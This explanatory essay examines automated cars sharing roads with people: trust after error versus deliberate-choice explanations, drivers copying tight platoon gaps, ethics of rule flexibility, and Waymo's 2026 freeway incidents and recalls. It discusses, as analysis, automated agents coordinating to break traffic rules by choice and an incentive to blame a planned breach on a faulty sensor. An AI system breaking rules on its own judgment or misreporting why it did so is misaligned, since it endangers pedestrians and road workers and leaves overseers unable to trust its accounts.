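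The partner then explained its advice. On one patrol it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak. On the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, *benevolence* (whether it had their interests at heart) and *integrity* (whether it acted honestly and on acceptable principles).

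| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability, error** | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| **Ability, choice** | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Benevolence, error** | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| **Benevolence, choice** | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Integrity, error** | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Integrity, choice** | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation almost completely restored the ratings for benevolence and integrity. The choice explanation left the integrity rating about the same and lowered the benevolence rating further. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human. However, both were only characters on a screen, which may have hidden a difference.

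Agents that coordinate to break a rule do so by choice, so an honest account of the breach resembles the explanation that failed. Companies therefore have a reason to blame a planned breach on a faulty sensor, which is another argument for keeping records they can't edit.

The result may not apply to every deviation, because the partner's job was to keep the participant safe and it put speed first. People might forgive a car that explained it had mounted the kerb to make way for an ambulance. The students also heard the explanation soon after the explosion, while the pedestrian who saw two cars run a red light would probably never hear one.

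### Drivers who copy the short gap

Outsiders can also trust what they see too much. A driver who passes many platoons without seeing an accident may start to think of a very short gap as normal.

In the simulator study *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), thirty people followed a car on a motorway under three conditions. They drove near platoons with gaps of 0.3 seconds (about 8 metres at 100 km/h), near platoons with gaps of 1.4 seconds (about 39 metres), and with no platoons. Participants followed more closely beside the tight platoons than beside the loose ones, and spent more time less than one second behind the car in front.

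The participants had no electronic link to the car ahead. At 100 km/h, a one-second gap is only 28 metres, but a car travels 42 metres before a human driver starts to brake. The platoon may be safe for its own vehicles and still make the next lane more dangerous.

Gouy and colleagues found no carry-over from one condition to the next, so the effect seemed to stop when the tight platoons were gone. That is reassuring if platoons are rare, but on a motorway full of them, drivers would seldom be free of their influence.

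Later experiments mostly examined related situations. In simulators and in recordings of real traffic, people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, which could be partly sensible if automated cars brake more smoothly. In another simulator experiment, drivers took over after the automation had held a gap of 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. They then followed more closely than they had at the start, especially after the shorter gap, and seemed unaware of the change. But the simulator drivers near motorway ramps did not follow a given type of vehicle more closely as the share of automated trucks grew. The evidence that drivers copy short gaps is therefore reasonably good beside very tight platoons and uncertain elsewhere.

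### Who should adapt to whom

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have considered the ethics of automated cars and human drivers sharing the road. Automated cars tend to follow the rules strictly, while people drive well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules on the way. Human drivers therefore need separate expectations for each kind of car, which Nyholm and Smids regard as a heavy mental load. Drivers would need a third set of expectations for automated cars that normally obey the rules but sometimes coordinate to break them.

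The engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton have argued that automated cars should treat traffic rules as flexibly as people do, because human drivers won't accept the cars otherwise. Nyholm and Smids reply that automated cars shouldn't copy bad human habits such as speeding, which exposes others to more risk than society has democratically agreed to accept.

Nyholm and Smids would sometimes prefer to make people drive more like machines, for example by fitting speed limiters or alcohol locks to ordinary cars. They argue that drivers never had a legal or moral freedom to speed, in answer to the possible objection that such measures take away drivers' freedom. They also argue that if automated driving proves much safer, people who keep driving themselves will have a duty to take extra precautions.

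That argument puts some of the burden on outsiders. However, Nyholm and Smids also hold that nobody should give people responsibilities that most could not manage. A driver can manage with a speed limiter, but a pedestrian cannot detect a radio agreement between two cars. On this view, the companies that run the cars would have to make the agreement safe for people who know nothing about it.

### Robotaxis in 2026

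Waymo's robotaxis provide the best recent evidence of how the public and officials react when automated cars break rules. None of the breaches described below was coordinated or justified, but they show how people respond when they see a rule broken, whatever the cause.

The most common breaches were minor. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco rose sharply in 2025, and the company received another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Nearly a quarter were for stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others were for obstructing traffic or blocking bike lanes.

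Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, defends the cars on the grounds that they stop briefly to let passengers in and out, and San Francisco has very little legal kerb space for that. With more than 1,200 robotaxis in the Bay Area, the 2026 figures come to very roughly one ticket per car every eight weeks. This is a fair defence of any single stop, but a cyclist who repeatedly has to swerve around a stopped robotaxi will learn not to expect a clear bike lane. At $115 a ticket, it may also be cheaper for the company to pay than to make its passengers walk further.

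Officials reacted much more strongly to the freeway incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video of it spread widely, as Kelety reported. The DMV banned Waymo's cars from California freeways, effective November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

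Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway trips elsewhere. Until then, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Two recalls followed within days. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Again, nobody was hurt. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways to avoid the closed-lane problem.

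The DMV had good reason to act before anyone was injured. Road workers rely on a lane closure much as pedestrians rely on a red light, often with their backs to the traffic. They stand to lose far more if a car drives through than they gain by not watching for one. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the eleven incidents without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, but the acceptable rate is so low that a few incidents in six weeks were enough to cause alarm.

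The order also covered every Waymo car, including those that had broken no rules. That makes sense when cars run similar software, because a fault in one is probably a fault in many. Three cars that make the same mistake together can also look as if they had planned it. If connected cars began to break rules under shared plans, officials might struggle to tell a plan from a shared fault, and might restrict the whole fleet until the company could show which had occurred.

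### Whether flexibility and a good record build trust

Strict obedience can also damage trust, partly because drivers behind an automated car may run into it when it stops unexpectedly. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users complained that robotaxis hesitated so long that another vehicle cut in, and one user avoided them in heavy traffic for fear of getting stuck. Users also missed having the small signals that drivers exchange, such as a flash of the headlights to say thank you or a short horn before a blind bend.

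However, the same users trusted robotaxis more because they drove at cautious speeds and followed the traffic rules strictly. Much of what annoyed them, such as hesitation and not sounding the horn before a blind bend, could be fixed without breaking the law. These users were also passengers, who may welcome an assertive manoeuvre that frightens someone on the pavement.

Zhang and colleagues argue that inflexible cars lose public trust, citing a Waymo car in Phoenix that brought traffic to a halt in 2023 when it would not follow a police officer's diversion. But drivers generally have to obey an officer who is directing traffic, so this is a better example of a car that failed to understand an instruction. Their other example, a car that will not cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, supports their case much better.

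A good safety record might also persuade people to tolerate some rule-breaking. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If a pedestrian concluded from this that only 5 per cent of the automated cars that run a red light would endanger anyone, *s* would be 0.05. Such cars could then run the light one time in 50, instead of one time in 1,001, before relying on the light stopped being worthwhile.

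But the company's figure does not support that conclusion. It compares crash rates in ordinary driving, when the cars stop at nearly all red lights, so it is poor evidence of how safe they would be if they ran them. The record also did not prevent the freeway order, which concerned a specific danger that might not show up in an average over all driving.

Many people were also not yet convinced that automated cars are safe. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 UK adults in which about 70 per cent would not feel comfortable in a car driving itself at 70 mph. In a study of 41,932 people in 51 countries, published in 2020, 44.4 per cent thought automated vehicles were somewhat or very safe. Robotaxi fleets have grown since then, and opinions may have changed. One robotaxi user described becoming more at ease after many trips without the problems they had feared.

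Users in the robotaxi study also had more trust in services that started in a few areas with a safety operator on board. An operator that wanted cars to cross on red together could likewise start at a few junctions, with the authority's permission and a sign at each one. It could also publish a record of every crossing on red, including those that made someone step back. Pedestrians at these junctions would know to look before stepping out, and people everywhere else could still rely on the light.
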